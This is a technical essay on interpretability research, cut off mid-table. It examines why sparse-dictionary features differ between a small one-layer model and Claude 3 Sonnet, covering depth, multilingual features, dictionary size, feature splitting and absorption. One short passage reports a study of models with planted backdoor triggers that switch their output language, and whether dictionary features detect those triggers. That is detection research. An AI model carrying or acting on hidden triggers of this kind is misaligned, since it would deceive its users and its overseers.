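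Sonnet's addition feature seems to require building on the results of earlier layers when the function "bar" adds only by calling "foo". A deep model can recognise this in two steps. First, at the word "foo" inside the definition of "bar", attention retrieves information from the definition of "foo", and the vector at that word comes to represent addition. Then, when "bar" appears again, attention in a later layer copies the result from that vector. In a one-layer model, attention runs only once, so the vector it retrieves from inside "bar" still represents only the word "foo".

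The MLP could partly compensate. At the later "bar", attention can deliver "foo", "goo", the plus sign and the multiplication sign, but both of the harder test programs contain all four. One contains "foo" more often and the other "goo", which does not show which function adds. If every program had the same layout, the MLP could identify the function that adds from the positions of the symbols. With several layouts, it could learn a separate case for each, but it would need more cases as programs became longer and more varied, while the two-step method would stay the same.

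*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves a theorem about this kind of problem, which is called function composition. Suppose that a text contains two tables with $n$ entries each. In the code example, the first table lists which function each function calls, and the second lists what each function does. The task is to look up an item in the first table and then look up the result in the second. A layer with $H$ attention heads, $d$ dimensions and $p$ bits per number cannot always succeed if

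$$H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n$$

The proof works by counting bits. Each head can pass on only $d+1$ numbers about the second table, which are the $d$ entries of a weighted sum and the total weight on that table. There are $n^n$ possible tables, so telling them apart takes $n\log_2 n$ bits. If the heads pass on fewer bits, at least two tables have the same effect on the final position, and the layer must answer some question wrongly for one of them.

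The theorem's limit does not cover small problems. With 128 dimensions, as in the one-layer model of 2023, and 16-bit numbers, a single head carries 129 × 16 = 2,064 bits. The theorem then applies only to tables of about 260 entries or more, far larger than a program with two helper functions. It shows that a single layer handles composition poorly as the problem grows, but it does not rule out that the one-layer model could have recognised the small test programs.

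A similar limit applies to a simpler skill, continuing a repeated pattern. In the induction task, the current token is A, A was followed by B earlier in the text, and the model should predict B. Two layers with one head each are enough. In the first layer, each position copies the token before it, so the vector at B also records that A came just before. In the second layer, attention from the current A finds the vector with that record and copies B. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer model must be exponentially larger than a two-layer model to do this. According to *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026), the product of a single layer's number of heads, dimension and precision must grow in proportion to the length of the text.

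The theory matches earlier experiments, cited by Sanford and colleagues, in which researchers struggled to train one-layer transformers on the induction task but succeeded with two layers. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough when the model must match several preceding tokens instead of one. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) points out that a single layer of fixed size also cannot match nested brackets in arbitrarily long texts, which a model must do to read code reliably.

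*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) describes each attention layer as one round of communication between positions, with the MLPs doing local computation between rounds. From the second round on, each message can include results computed from earlier messages.

Some kinds of abstract feature are still possible in one layer. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages could work from a list of names. One group of neurons could detect "Bridge" after "Golden Gate", another could detect the Chinese name, and a single dictionary feature could cover both groups. No token position would need a result computed at another position. Whether a model learns such a list depends on how much it can store and on whether the list helps it predict its training data.

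### Token features in larger models

If size and depth make features more abstract, token features should be rarer in larger models. Cho, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, which covers 3.9 million features from public dictionaries for six models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters.

For each feature, they took the 20 tokens with the highest activations and calculated two numbers. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activations, the gap ratio is

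$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

Lexical purity is the share of a feature's 20 tokens that match the most common one, ignoring capitalization. The team's program also grouped word forms that share a stem. A single-token feature needs a gap ratio of at least 0.3 and a purity of at least 0.6. The token must also begin a word, which excludes fragments from the middle of words. For example, if a feature's two highest activations are 10 and 6, and 14 of its 20 tokens are forms of "triangle", its gap ratio is 0.4 and its purity is 0.7, so it passes.

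The prevalence of these features falls as models grow:

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Dictionary's expansion factor | Single-token features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 12 | 32 | 1.48% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 billion | 26 | 7.1 | 0.47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 42 | 4.6 | 0.14% |

Cho and colleagues calculated their percentages by dividing the number of single-token features by the number of features in one layer's dictionary, but the GPT-2 count covers all 12 layers. Across those layers, GPT-2 has 364 single-token features out of 294,912, or 0.12%. If the Gemma counts also cover all layers, the corresponding shares are about 0.02% and 0.003%, a steeper decline than in the original percentages.

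The rule is also very strict. Without the complete-word requirement, GPT-2 would have 4,227 single-token features instead of 364. The gap ratio can also exclude some of the clearest cases, such as a feature that fires equally strongly on "triangle" and "Triangle", which has a gap ratio of zero if those are its two highest activations. But like the working test from 2023, the rule can't distinguish a feature for "the" everywhere from one for "the" in mathematics. The low percentages therefore don't mean that about 99% of the features are abstract.

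GPT-2 is hard to compare with the Gemma models because its tokenizer, training data and dictionary all differ. It has 331 single-token features in layer 0, which is the input to the first layer, before any attention. Layer 1, after one round of attention and one MLP, has only 17. In the Gemma dictionaries, layer 0 is the output of the first layer, so the Gemma counts leave out that layer's input, where GPT-2 has nearly all its single-token features.

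Different expansion factors probably also explain part of the decline, but not all of it. In GPT-2, Cho and colleagues found that prevalence rose from 0.8% with an expansion factor of 4 to 1.48% with a factor of 32. Even the lower figure is well above the 0.14% of Gemma 2 9B, which has a similar expansion factor of 4.6.

The two Gemma 2 models are a better comparison because they share a tokenizer and a family of dictionaries. But the larger model has 16 more layers, so the fall from 0.47% to 0.14% could come from depth, width or both. Comparing only their first layers would hold the amount of processing fixed. Cho and colleagues report that the share in those layers falls from 0.50% to 0.01%, which would be strong evidence that size matters even without extra layers.

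These two figures seem to come from different methods. The 0.50% matches the study's count from a second method, which compares each feature's direction with the token encodings. By that count, the first layer has almost the same number of single-token features in both models, with 82 in the 2B model and 76 in the 9B model. But the method is a poor measure of prevalence because it accepts at most the top 1% of features in each layer. The study therefore does not establish whether a larger model has fewer single-token features at the same depth.

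In the 9B model, the second method's counts are high in the early and late layers. They reach 157 in layer 4, fall to 42 in layers 25 and 26, and rise to 141 in the last layer. This fits the earlier evidence that middle layers are less closely tied to tokens. The late rise probably reflects features that predict tokens.

Even if single-token features do become rarer in larger models, abstract features may not take their place. In the team's fitted trends, a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the prevalence of single-token features to about a third, but it also cuts the prevalence of features that the team classifies as concepts to about half. Polysemantic features stay about as common. All these trends rest on the same three models, so they are only rough descriptions.

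The team also removed single-token features from models as they ran. This significantly lowered the logit of the feature's token in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model with one family of dictionaries. In the Gemma models, removing early features disrupted later layers 4 to 16 times as much as removing late features did, while late features had the larger direct effect on the output. Later layers of a deep model can therefore use token features for further computation, which is not possible in the one-layer model.

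The kinds of token also differ. In layer 0 of GPT-2, two-thirds of the single-token features are for moderately common words, ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency, and only 5.7% are for the 1,000 most common tokens. Cho and colleagues suggest that models can represent very common words by combining several features, which is consistent with the one-layer model having hundreds of features for "the".

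### A sudden jump in the Pythia models

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) reported a much more abrupt effect of size. They compared ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and tracked features for subjects such as physics, law and philosophy. In models below 200 million parameters, fewer than 5% of these features were active. The share rose by 92.9 percentage points between 160 million and 410 million parameters, to about 95%.

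The method makes it doubtful that models below this apparent threshold are unable to represent academic subjects. The team trained a dictionary only on the largest model, using its last-token activations on 26,074 multiple-choice exam questions. The dictionary had just 512 features, and only one could fire per question. A language model labelled each feature from ten examples, and the team kept the features whose labels led to at most one mistake on ten further examples.

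To use this dictionary on a smaller model, they rotated the smaller model's activations to match those of the largest as closely as possible:

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \lVert X_{\text{small}}W - X_{\text{12B}}\rVert_F$$

Each row of $X$ contains the activations for one question, and $W$ can rotate them but not stretch them. The team then counted which of the 12B model's features fired on the rotated activations. This tests whether a small model represents the questions the same way as the 12B model. The test cannot detect features that the small model has but the 12B dictionary lacks.

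The rotation also works worst for the smallest models. Sawmya and colleagues measured how well it preserved the relationships between individual questions. The correlation with the 12B model was only 0.34 for the 14M model, and it rose sharply from the 410M model onwards, where the number of active features also jumps. A second measure, of overall geometry, stayed above 0.9 even for the smallest model. But the dictionary depends on finer differences because it assigns each question just one of 512 features. If the alignment is poor, many different questions may activate the same few features, and the remaining features then count as inactive. A gradual improvement in alignment could therefore look as if concepts had suddenly appeared.

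Even if the jump is real, either size or depth could explain it, because the 410M model has 24 layers, twice as many as the 160M model. The number of layers cannot be the only factor, since the 1B model has only 16 layers yet activates nearly all the features. Training a separate dictionary for each model, as Heap and colleagues did when they measured token entropy, would be a fairer way to look for a threshold.

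### Features shared between languages

Translations test invariance more directly, because a text can keep its meaning while almost all of its tokens change. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

The researchers took paragraphs on a range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each version, they recorded the set of features that fired anywhere in the text. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets for two languages, the overlap is

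$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If 1,000 features fire on an English paragraph, 1,000 on its French translation and 400 on both, the overlap is 400/1,600, or 25%. The researchers compared the overlap between translations with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs, since some features fire on almost any text.

In both models, features near the beginning and end of the network are mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle are more often shared. Haiku shares more features between languages than the smaller model does, and the difference is especially clear for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, which do not share an alphabet. This is good evidence that larger models share more features between languages, but it does not show how much of the increase comes from extra layers and how much from extra parameters. Anthropic has not disclosed Haiku's size.

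Multilingual features also form in models smaller than Haiku or Sonnet. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2026), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained small models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Their main models had 12 layers and 177.6 million parameters, more than half of them in the token encodings. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the training data, and the other four languages split the rest equally. Another model was trained without English. The team trained the tokenizer on equal amounts of all five languages, so its vocabulary did not favour the language that dominated a model's training data.

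They then trained cross-layer transcoders, a type of sparse dictionary in which a feature reads the input to one layer's MLP and helps predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. To measure how multilingual a feature is, they took the short passages on which it fires and calculated the entropy of their distribution across the five languages, scaled from 0 to 1. A feature that fires in only one language scores 0, one that fires equally often in two scores 0.43, and one that fires equally often in all five scores 1. A high score does not guarantee that the feature represents a meaning, since a feature for full stops could also fire equally often in all five. To support the scores, they also examined features that helped the models complete sentences in different languages. In the middle layers, they found groups of features that represented similar content across languages.

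Harrasse and colleagues found that the average score, weighted by how often each feature fires, is low in the early layers, rises in the middle and falls towards the end. The pattern is similar for all the language mixtures. It also holds in the model without English, where the score peaks in layers 5 and 6. Shared features therefore do not depend on English, or any other language, dominating the training data.

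All of these models were trained on several languages, and even the 90% English mixture contained 2.5% of each of the others. The experiment shows that the balance between languages has little effect on where shared features appear, but it does not test whether a model trained almost entirely on English would develop them.

Depth is harder to judge from this study. The team also trained models with four layers and 68.5 million parameters on translated children's stories. In these models, scores were similar across all layers instead of rising and falling. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the rise and fall needs a minimum model size. But the small models differed from the larger ones in depth, total size and training text, so any of these could explain the result. Similar scores also do not mean that the small models lack shared features.

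In some of the 12-layer models, the first layer already had features that link words with the same meaning in different languages. This happened when the tokenizer kept words whole, so the model did not need to assemble them first. One round of attention and one MLP can therefore be enough to connect some translations, which fits the example of a list of names for the bridge. The transcoders were trained on passages only 16 tokens long, so the study provides little evidence about features that depend on longer contexts.

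The effect of the language mixture on overlap is less clear. Harrasse and colleagues report that between 77% and 84% of the features specific to another language overlapped with those specific to English, and that the overlap rose with the share of English. But they define a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the passages on which it fires are in that language. A feature can meet this definition for two languages only if exactly half of its passages are in each. The reported overlaps are therefore impossible under the stated definition, so they are not good evidence that more English increases the overlap between languages.

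Studies of other models support the general finding. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Llama 3 8B and an 8-billion-parameter model from the multilingual Aya family. They found features for grammatical concepts that many unrelated languages share, and tested whether these features influenced the models' output. The features are abstract because they do not depend on one language's vocabulary, but they concern grammar rather than a text's subject.

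*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* identifies 503 features, out of about 2 million across all layers, that several languages share in the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Suppressing the features common to all 15 languages studied made the model worse at predicting text in each language by a similar amount. The count depends on the selection method, so it is not an estimate of how many multilingual features the model has.

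| Study | Model | Layers | Evidence of shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrasse and colleagues | 68.5 million parameters | 4 | Similar multilingual scores in every layer |
| Harrasse and colleagues | 177.6 million | 12 | Scores highest in the middle layers |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* | Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | Some features common to 15 languages |
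| Brinkmann and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and an Aya model of the same size | 32 in Llama | Features for grammatical concepts |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed | Undisclosed | More than twice the shared proportion of a smaller model |

Size may still determine which features a model shares. Small models can share some features across languages, but larger ones tend to share more. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with planted triggers that make them switch to French or German. At a strict threshold, no dictionary feature detected both triggers in the 1B model, but the 8B model had such features in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared. Artificial triggers are a narrow case, but the result agrees with the comparison between Haiku and the smaller model.

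### What the training data made possible

The one-layer model accepted only text, so it could not have had features that respond to images, even with more layers. The response of Sonnet's bridge feature to images is therefore not evidence that depth or size produced the difference from 2023.

The explanation applies less strictly to languages, because the Pile is mostly English but contains other languages, and the one-layer model developed features for several scripts. Arabic script made up 0.13% of its 100 billion training tokens, or about 130 million. In the 90% English mixture of Harrasse and colleagues, Arabic made up 2.5% of 3.55 billion tokens, or about 89 million. The one-layer model was therefore trained on more Arabic tokens, though probably fewer Arabic words, because its tokenizer often splits a single letter into two tokens.

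Arabic's share of the training data matters because training minimises the average loss over all tokens. A new feature that lowers the loss on every Arabic token by 0.1 would lower the average loss by 0.00013 in the one-layer model's data and by 0.0025 in the 90% English mixture, about 19 times as much. A model with only 512 neurons gains little from using them to connect Arabic words with their English equivalents when so many English patterns would lower the loss more.

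Splitting letters into tokens makes the task even harder. In the 12-layer models, the tokenizer often split Arabic words into several fragments, and Harrasse and colleagues found that the first layers, up to layer 3, mainly reassembled them. Shared features still appeared in the middle layers. The one-layer model had to assemble a word from fragments smaller than letters, connect it with its meaning and predict the next token, all in a single layer.

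A feature shared across languages is also more useful in a deep model, which can represent a meaning in the middle layers and then select the output language near the end. In the 12-layer models, a small number of frequently active features in the last layers did much to set the output language. Replacing one language's late features with another's made words in the new language much more likely, although producing the exact word usually required further changes. In a one-layer model, a shared feature affects the logits directly. If it raises the probability of both "bridge" and its Arabic equivalent, other features have to suppress the word in the wrong language. They can do this because features' contributions to the logits add, but separate features for each language may be simpler and just as useful.

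Training data explain much less about code. The Pile contains a lot of code, and the one-layer model learned features for HTML tags, variable names and software licences. It had examples it could use to learn what functions do, but only one layer to connect a function's name with a definition elsewhere in the program. Limited depth is therefore a better explanation than missing data for the addition feature. The model's 512 neurons could also have been too few, and testing that would require training a one-layer model with many more neurons on the same text.

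## What dictionary size changes

Both Anthropic teams trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same activations, so the effect of size is easier to isolate than the effect of depth or training data. The most visible effect of size in both studies is feature splitting, in which several more specific features in a larger dictionary replace one feature from a smaller one.

### How one feature becomes several

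Base64 text is the best-documented example of one feature splitting into several as the dictionary grows. In the one-layer model's smallest dictionary, which has 512 features, a single feature seems to fire on all base64 text. In the dictionary with 4,096 features, Bricken and colleagues found three features that together cover the same text, and in the one with 16,384 they found many more.

One of the three features fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. They predict much the same tokens, except that the digit feature predicts another digit much less strongly. This is probably because the tokenizer merges adjacent digits. An "8" followed by a "9" would normally form the single token "89", so a single-digit token is evidence that the next token is not a digit, even in a random string.

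The remaining feature seemed to follow no rule until the team noticed that it responded to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They then decoded the passages that activated each feature most strongly. Only this feature's passages contained stretches of readable characters, so it appears to detect base64 that encodes text. The model had learned this distinction, but the smallest dictionary was too coarse to reveal it.

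The general feature tends to disappear instead of staying alongside the new ones, because replacing it lowers the L1 penalty. Suppose the activations are $\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{e}$ on letters and $\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{e}$ on digits, where $\mathbf{c}$ has length 1 and $\mathbf{e}$ is perpendicular to it with length 0.3. A single feature along $\mathbf{c}$ leaves a squared error of $0.3^2 = 0.09$ on every token. A larger dictionary could keep this feature and add two more, along $\mathbf{e}$ and $-\mathbf{e}$. Two features would then fire on each token, with a total activation of 1.3. Alternatively, it could replace the general feature with one along $\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{e}$ and one along $\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{e}$. Only one would then fire on each token, with an activation of $\sqrt{1.09}$, or about 1.04. Both solutions remove the error, but the second has a lower L1 penalty and needs two features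 instead of three.

The smallest one-layer dictionary has three features for technical writing, and the larger ones divide these by subject and by word, for example separating "the" from "a". Some features in a larger dictionary combine parts of several features from a smaller one, so the features do not form a simple family tree. The finer features also predict different words. The general feature for "the" in mathematics favours words like "denominator", while a machine-learning version in the dictionary with 16,384 features favours "dataset" and "classifier". This suggests that the model itself treats the two cases differently.

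Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries give a summary of it. The same pattern appears in Sonnet, where Templeton and colleagues describe a San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary that splits into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

### From single tokens to tokens in context

Splitting may also explain the single-token features in very small dictionaries, such as the one for "P" at the start of a word. These features puzzled Bricken and colleagues because the model can learn which tokens usually follow "P" without using its MLP, through the direct path from a token's encoding to the output.

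The team's explanation is that the model has many features for "P" in different contexts, each with its own effect on the prediction. A dictionary with only 512 features cannot give each of them a direction, so it merges them into one feature that no longer depends on context. In larger dictionaries, the team found many "P" features that fire in different contexts. A single-token feature can therefore result from a small dictionary rather than from the model ignoring context.

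Growing a dictionary this way makes features rely more on context, but they still depend on the token. A feature for "P" in a certain kind of text, for example, needs a "P" to activate. Growth also doesn't always make single-token features rarer. In GPT-2 Small, their share rises with dictionary size, according to *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, though the paper's test can also count a token-in-context feature as a single-token one.

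### Did size produce the abstract features?

Feature splitting suggests that dictionary size, which reached 34 million features for Sonnet, did not make Sonnet's features abstract. If a larger dictionary mainly makes features more specific, it should divide "San Francisco" into narrower features rather than turn "the" in mathematics into a feature for inner conflict. Sonnet's code-error, addition and inner-conflict features also come from its smallest dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* expanded the dictionary for its one-layer model to 256 times the number of neurons and did not report similarly abstract features.

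The claim about specificity has some systematic support. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines how a text's script, wording, language and meaning affect which features are active in Gemma 3 27B. Increasing the dictionary from about 16,000 features to 262,000 left the results nearly identical at every layer. This is good evidence that a sixteenfold increase has little effect on the average balance between form and meaning, though a few new abstract features might not show up in an average.

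A feature can be both specific and abstract, however, because a larger dictionary can narrow a feature's subject without tying it to particular words. The smallest Sonnet dictionary has a feature for popular tourist attractions, which fires on the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. The largest has a narrower feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which still responds to the bridge's name in many languages.

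Finding the code-error feature in the smallest Sonnet dictionary also does not show that 4,096 features would have been enough, since even that dictionary is eight times as large as the largest one-layer dictionary. Comparing expansion factors would be fairer, but Anthropic has not published the width of Sonnet's residual stream. If it had 4,096 dimensions, the smallest Sonnet dictionary would have an expansion factor of 256, the same as the largest one-layer dictionary. With 8,192 dimensions, the factor would be 128. Even with the same expansion factor, a Sonnet dictionary could cover a smaller share of the model's features, because Sonnet probably has far more of them.

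There is some evidence that a small dictionary can hold features for meanings. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on a four-layer model that had learned from simple children's stories. One of these dictionaries, with only 300 features, had a feature that fires on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue", which are related in meaning but not spelling. But female characters are very common in children's stories, and a group of English words is a much easier concept than an error in a program.

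The evidence from the 256-fold expansion is also incomplete. The hundred or more features for "the" come from the second-largest dictionary, and Bricken and colleagues do not describe a systematic search of the largest one for abstract features. Their larger dictionaries added more than variations on common words. For example, the features for Australia, Canada and Africa come from a dictionary with more than 16,384 features.

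Replacing the MLP's activations with the output of the largest one-layer dictionary preserved 94.5% of the MLP's contribution to predicting text. If the MLP relied heavily on abstract features that the dictionary had missed, this figure should have been lower. The dictionary could have split such features into narrow pieces, but then the abstract features should have been easier to see in the smaller dictionaries, which the team studied more closely.

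The argument holds up fairly well, although no one has run the most direct test, which would be to train dictionaries with 4,096 and 131,072 features on Sonnet's middle layer and look for the same concepts. If features for code errors and inner conflict still appeared, dictionary size could not explain why the one-layer dictionaries lacked them.

### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Dictionary size matters much more for how many concepts have their own feature. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature in the two larger Sonnet dictionaries. The smallest dictionary had no equivalent group, and none of its nearest features seemed related, so splitting cannot easily explain the earthquake features.

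To study coverage more systematically, the team gave Sonnet short prompts such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet described each feature based on text that activates it, and a person judged whether the description identified the specific concept. A description of mid-20th-century physicists would fail, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" would be just enough to pass.

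Even in the largest dictionary, the team found features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, though Sonnet can list all of them and name dozens of streets in many.

How often a concept appears in text largely determines whether a dictionary has a feature for it. The test covered chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each category. The names were chosen to be single words with few other meanings. Each name's frequency is the number of times it appears between two spaces in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. This measure is rough because it also counts uses of "lead" that don't refer to the metal.

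In all three dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature was slightly below

$$p \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

where $N_{\text{alive}}$ is the number of alive features. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with roughly a billion alive features. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

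The main one-layer dictionary has 3,928 live features out of 4,096, so the rule gives a threshold of about one in 3,900 tokens. Arabic script accounts for one token in 770, well above the threshold. A landmark mentioned once in ten million tokens is about 2,500 times too rare. The table shows the same calculation for the other dictionaries.

| Dictionary | Alive features | Approximate threshold | A landmark named once in 10 million tokens |
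|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, main | 3,928 | 1 in 3,900 tokens | 2,500 times too rare |
| One-layer model, largest | At most 131,072 | 1 in 131,000 | At least 76 times too rare |
| Sonnet, smallest | About 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 times too rare |
| Sonnet, middle | About 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 4 times too rare |
| Sonnet, largest | About 12 million | 1 in 12 million | Just common enough |

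The one-layer rows are an extrapolation, because Templeton and colleagues measured the rule in the middle of a much larger model and for concepts with one-word names, whereas Arabic script is a context that can last for thousands of tokens. The feature for "pone", the journal abbreviation, in the main one-layer dictionary provides a rough check. It fires on about one token in 5,000, so by the rule it should have had close to an even chance of appearing in the dictionary.

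If the rule holds even approximately, we should not expect the 2023 dictionaries to contain a Golden Gate Bridge feature, whatever the model had learned. Their lack of features for individual landmarks is therefore not evidence that the one-layer model was shallow. But dictionary size is a poor explanation for their lack of features for errors in code, sadness and disagreement, because these concepts come up often.

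A dictionary that lacks a feature for a concept can still capture that information in its reconstruction by combining other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent by activating a feature for large non-capital cities together with one for places in New York State.

The rule could help explain why the bridge feature is multilingual. The bridge's Japanese or Greek name must be far rarer in the training data than its English name, and is probably too rare to have a feature of its own. A much larger dictionary might split the feature by language, just as larger dictionaries split San Francisco by topic. This is speculation, but if it is right, making a dictionary larger could eventually make its features less abstract.

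### Where additional features go

A simple model can reproduce the frequency rule. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) assumes that each concept is either present or absent and needs one feature. If concept $i$ appears on a share $p_i$ of tokens, giving it a feature lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. A dictionary with $N$ features therefore minimizes the loss by covering the $N$ most common concepts. If the frequency of the $n$th most common concept is roughly proportional to $1/n$, as it is for words in many texts, the frequency threshold for getting a feature falls in proportion to $1/N$.

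Some of what a model represents may vary continuously instead of being present or absent. Michaud and colleagues trained small dictionaries on points from a circle. Loss kept falling as the dictionaries divided the circle into smaller arcs, with one feature for each, until they had used dozens of features. If real activations contain common structures like this, a larger dictionary could use its additional features to divide them more finely and never represent rare concepts. In one simulation with a single structure of this kind, a dictionary with 100 million features covered only 3 million distinct concepts.

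Michaud and colleagues do not know whether this happens in real models. When their artificial data also varied in strength, as real activations often do, the dictionaries soon stopped dividing it. The results from Sonnet are mildly reassuring too. The frequency threshold fell about as fast as the number of alive features grew, whereas it should have fallen more slowly if the larger dictionaries had used most of their additional features for finer divisions.

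The benefit of additional features also depends on the layer. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Geometric Wall* that reconstruction improves with dictionary size at different rates in different layers of two models. The shape of the activations predicts the rate better than depth alone. The same expansion factor might therefore add different amounts of detail in Sonnet's middle layer and in the one-layer model's MLP.

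### New features and finer features

Researchers can test directly whether a larger dictionary contains new information or only finer versions of what a smaller one had. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called stitching, which inserts features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a feature improves the reconstruction, the feature contributes information the smaller dictionary lacked. If adding it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the stitched version counts it twice.

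The team applied this method to eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features. Features whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction when added to it, so the team classed these as new. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) were new compared with the smallest. Adding all of them to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. Chance differences between training runs cannot explain most of the new features, because 94% of features had a counterpart when the team compared dictionaries of the same size.

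A larger dictionary can add features for common phrases as well as for abstract concepts. One of the new features fires on "make sure". Leask and colleagues also measured how well the single best feature in each dictionary could classify texts, for example by language or by whether a product review was positive. Accuracy did not rise consistently with dictionary size, and the pattern differed between datasets.

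Some of the larger dictionary's features that were not new resembled several features of the smaller dictionary at once, rather than coming from a simple split of one feature. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with only one.

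To look for GPT-2 features that are combinations of others, a second dictionary was trained on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The parts also closely resembled features from a dictionary of about 3,000 features trained on GPT-2's activations in the usual way.

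For a feature like Einstein, the more general ideas were already in the small dictionary, and the large one combined them into a single unit. The capital E shows that even a feature for a person can include information about spelling. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many features contain information that these parts don't capture. Leask and colleagues studied only two models and no dictionaries as large as Sonnet's.

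Many features stay roughly the same as a dictionary grows. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports the share of a dictionary's features that have a close match in the larger dictionaries of the same series, again with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The share is 59.2% for a dictionary with 512 features, 72.6% for one with 4,096 and 48.5% for one with 32,768. The features without a match did not necessarily split. When the size stayed at 32,768 and only the number of features that could be active at once changed, 50.3% of the features had a match, so much of the turnover may have nothing to do with size.

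### How general features develop holes

A feature can keep its direction in a larger dictionary but stop firing on some of the text it used to cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. It can happen whenever one feature implies another. For example, "short" starts with S, so a dictionary with one feature for "short" and another for words starting with S should activate both on that word. The dictionary can activate only the "short" feature instead if that feature also includes the "starts with S" direction. This improves sparsity without changing the reconstruction, but the general feature now fires on words starting with S except "short".

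This case occurred in a dictionary of about 16,000 features for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. The "starts with S" feature worked well on most words but did not fire on "short". The feature for "short" pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active as the general feature usually is, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the first letter. Removing this part of the "short" feature's direction eliminated most of the feature's effect on the model's ability to name the letter.

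Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general feature is completely off and a single specific feature takes over. The measure also does not work in the model's last layers, where attention has already copied the first-letter information to another position.

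The same thing happened to a feature based on meaning rather than spelling, the feature for female words in the model of children's stories. In the dictionary with 1,000 features, this general feature no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate feature for "Lily" fired instead. Someone who looked only at the larger dictionary might wrongly conclude that the model does not treat Lily as a female name.

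General features are the most vulnerable to absorption because they cover the largest number of specific cases. Enlarging a standard dictionary could therefore make a model look less abstract than it is. This is another reason to doubt that dictionary size produced Sonnet's abstract features, although Templeton and colleagues did not measure absorption.

### Keeping general and specific features together

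Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka dictionaries, named after Russian nesting dolls, to prevent this. They put the features in a fixed order and train several dictionaries at once, each consisting of the first $m$ features. Leaving out a term that reduces dead features, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features alone. In the main experiment, on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. A limit on the average number of active features took the place of the L1 penalty.

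If the feature for female words is among the first 2,048 and the one for "Lily" comes later, the smallest dictionary has to represent "Lily" without the specific feature. Turning off the general feature on that name would then increase the smallest dictionary's error, which outweighs the saving that causes absorption. On the children's stories, a Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 features had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue" and a general feature that fired on female names without exception.

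With an average of 40 active features per token, the results on Gemma 2 2B were:

| | Standard dictionary | Matryoshka dictionary |
|---|---|---|
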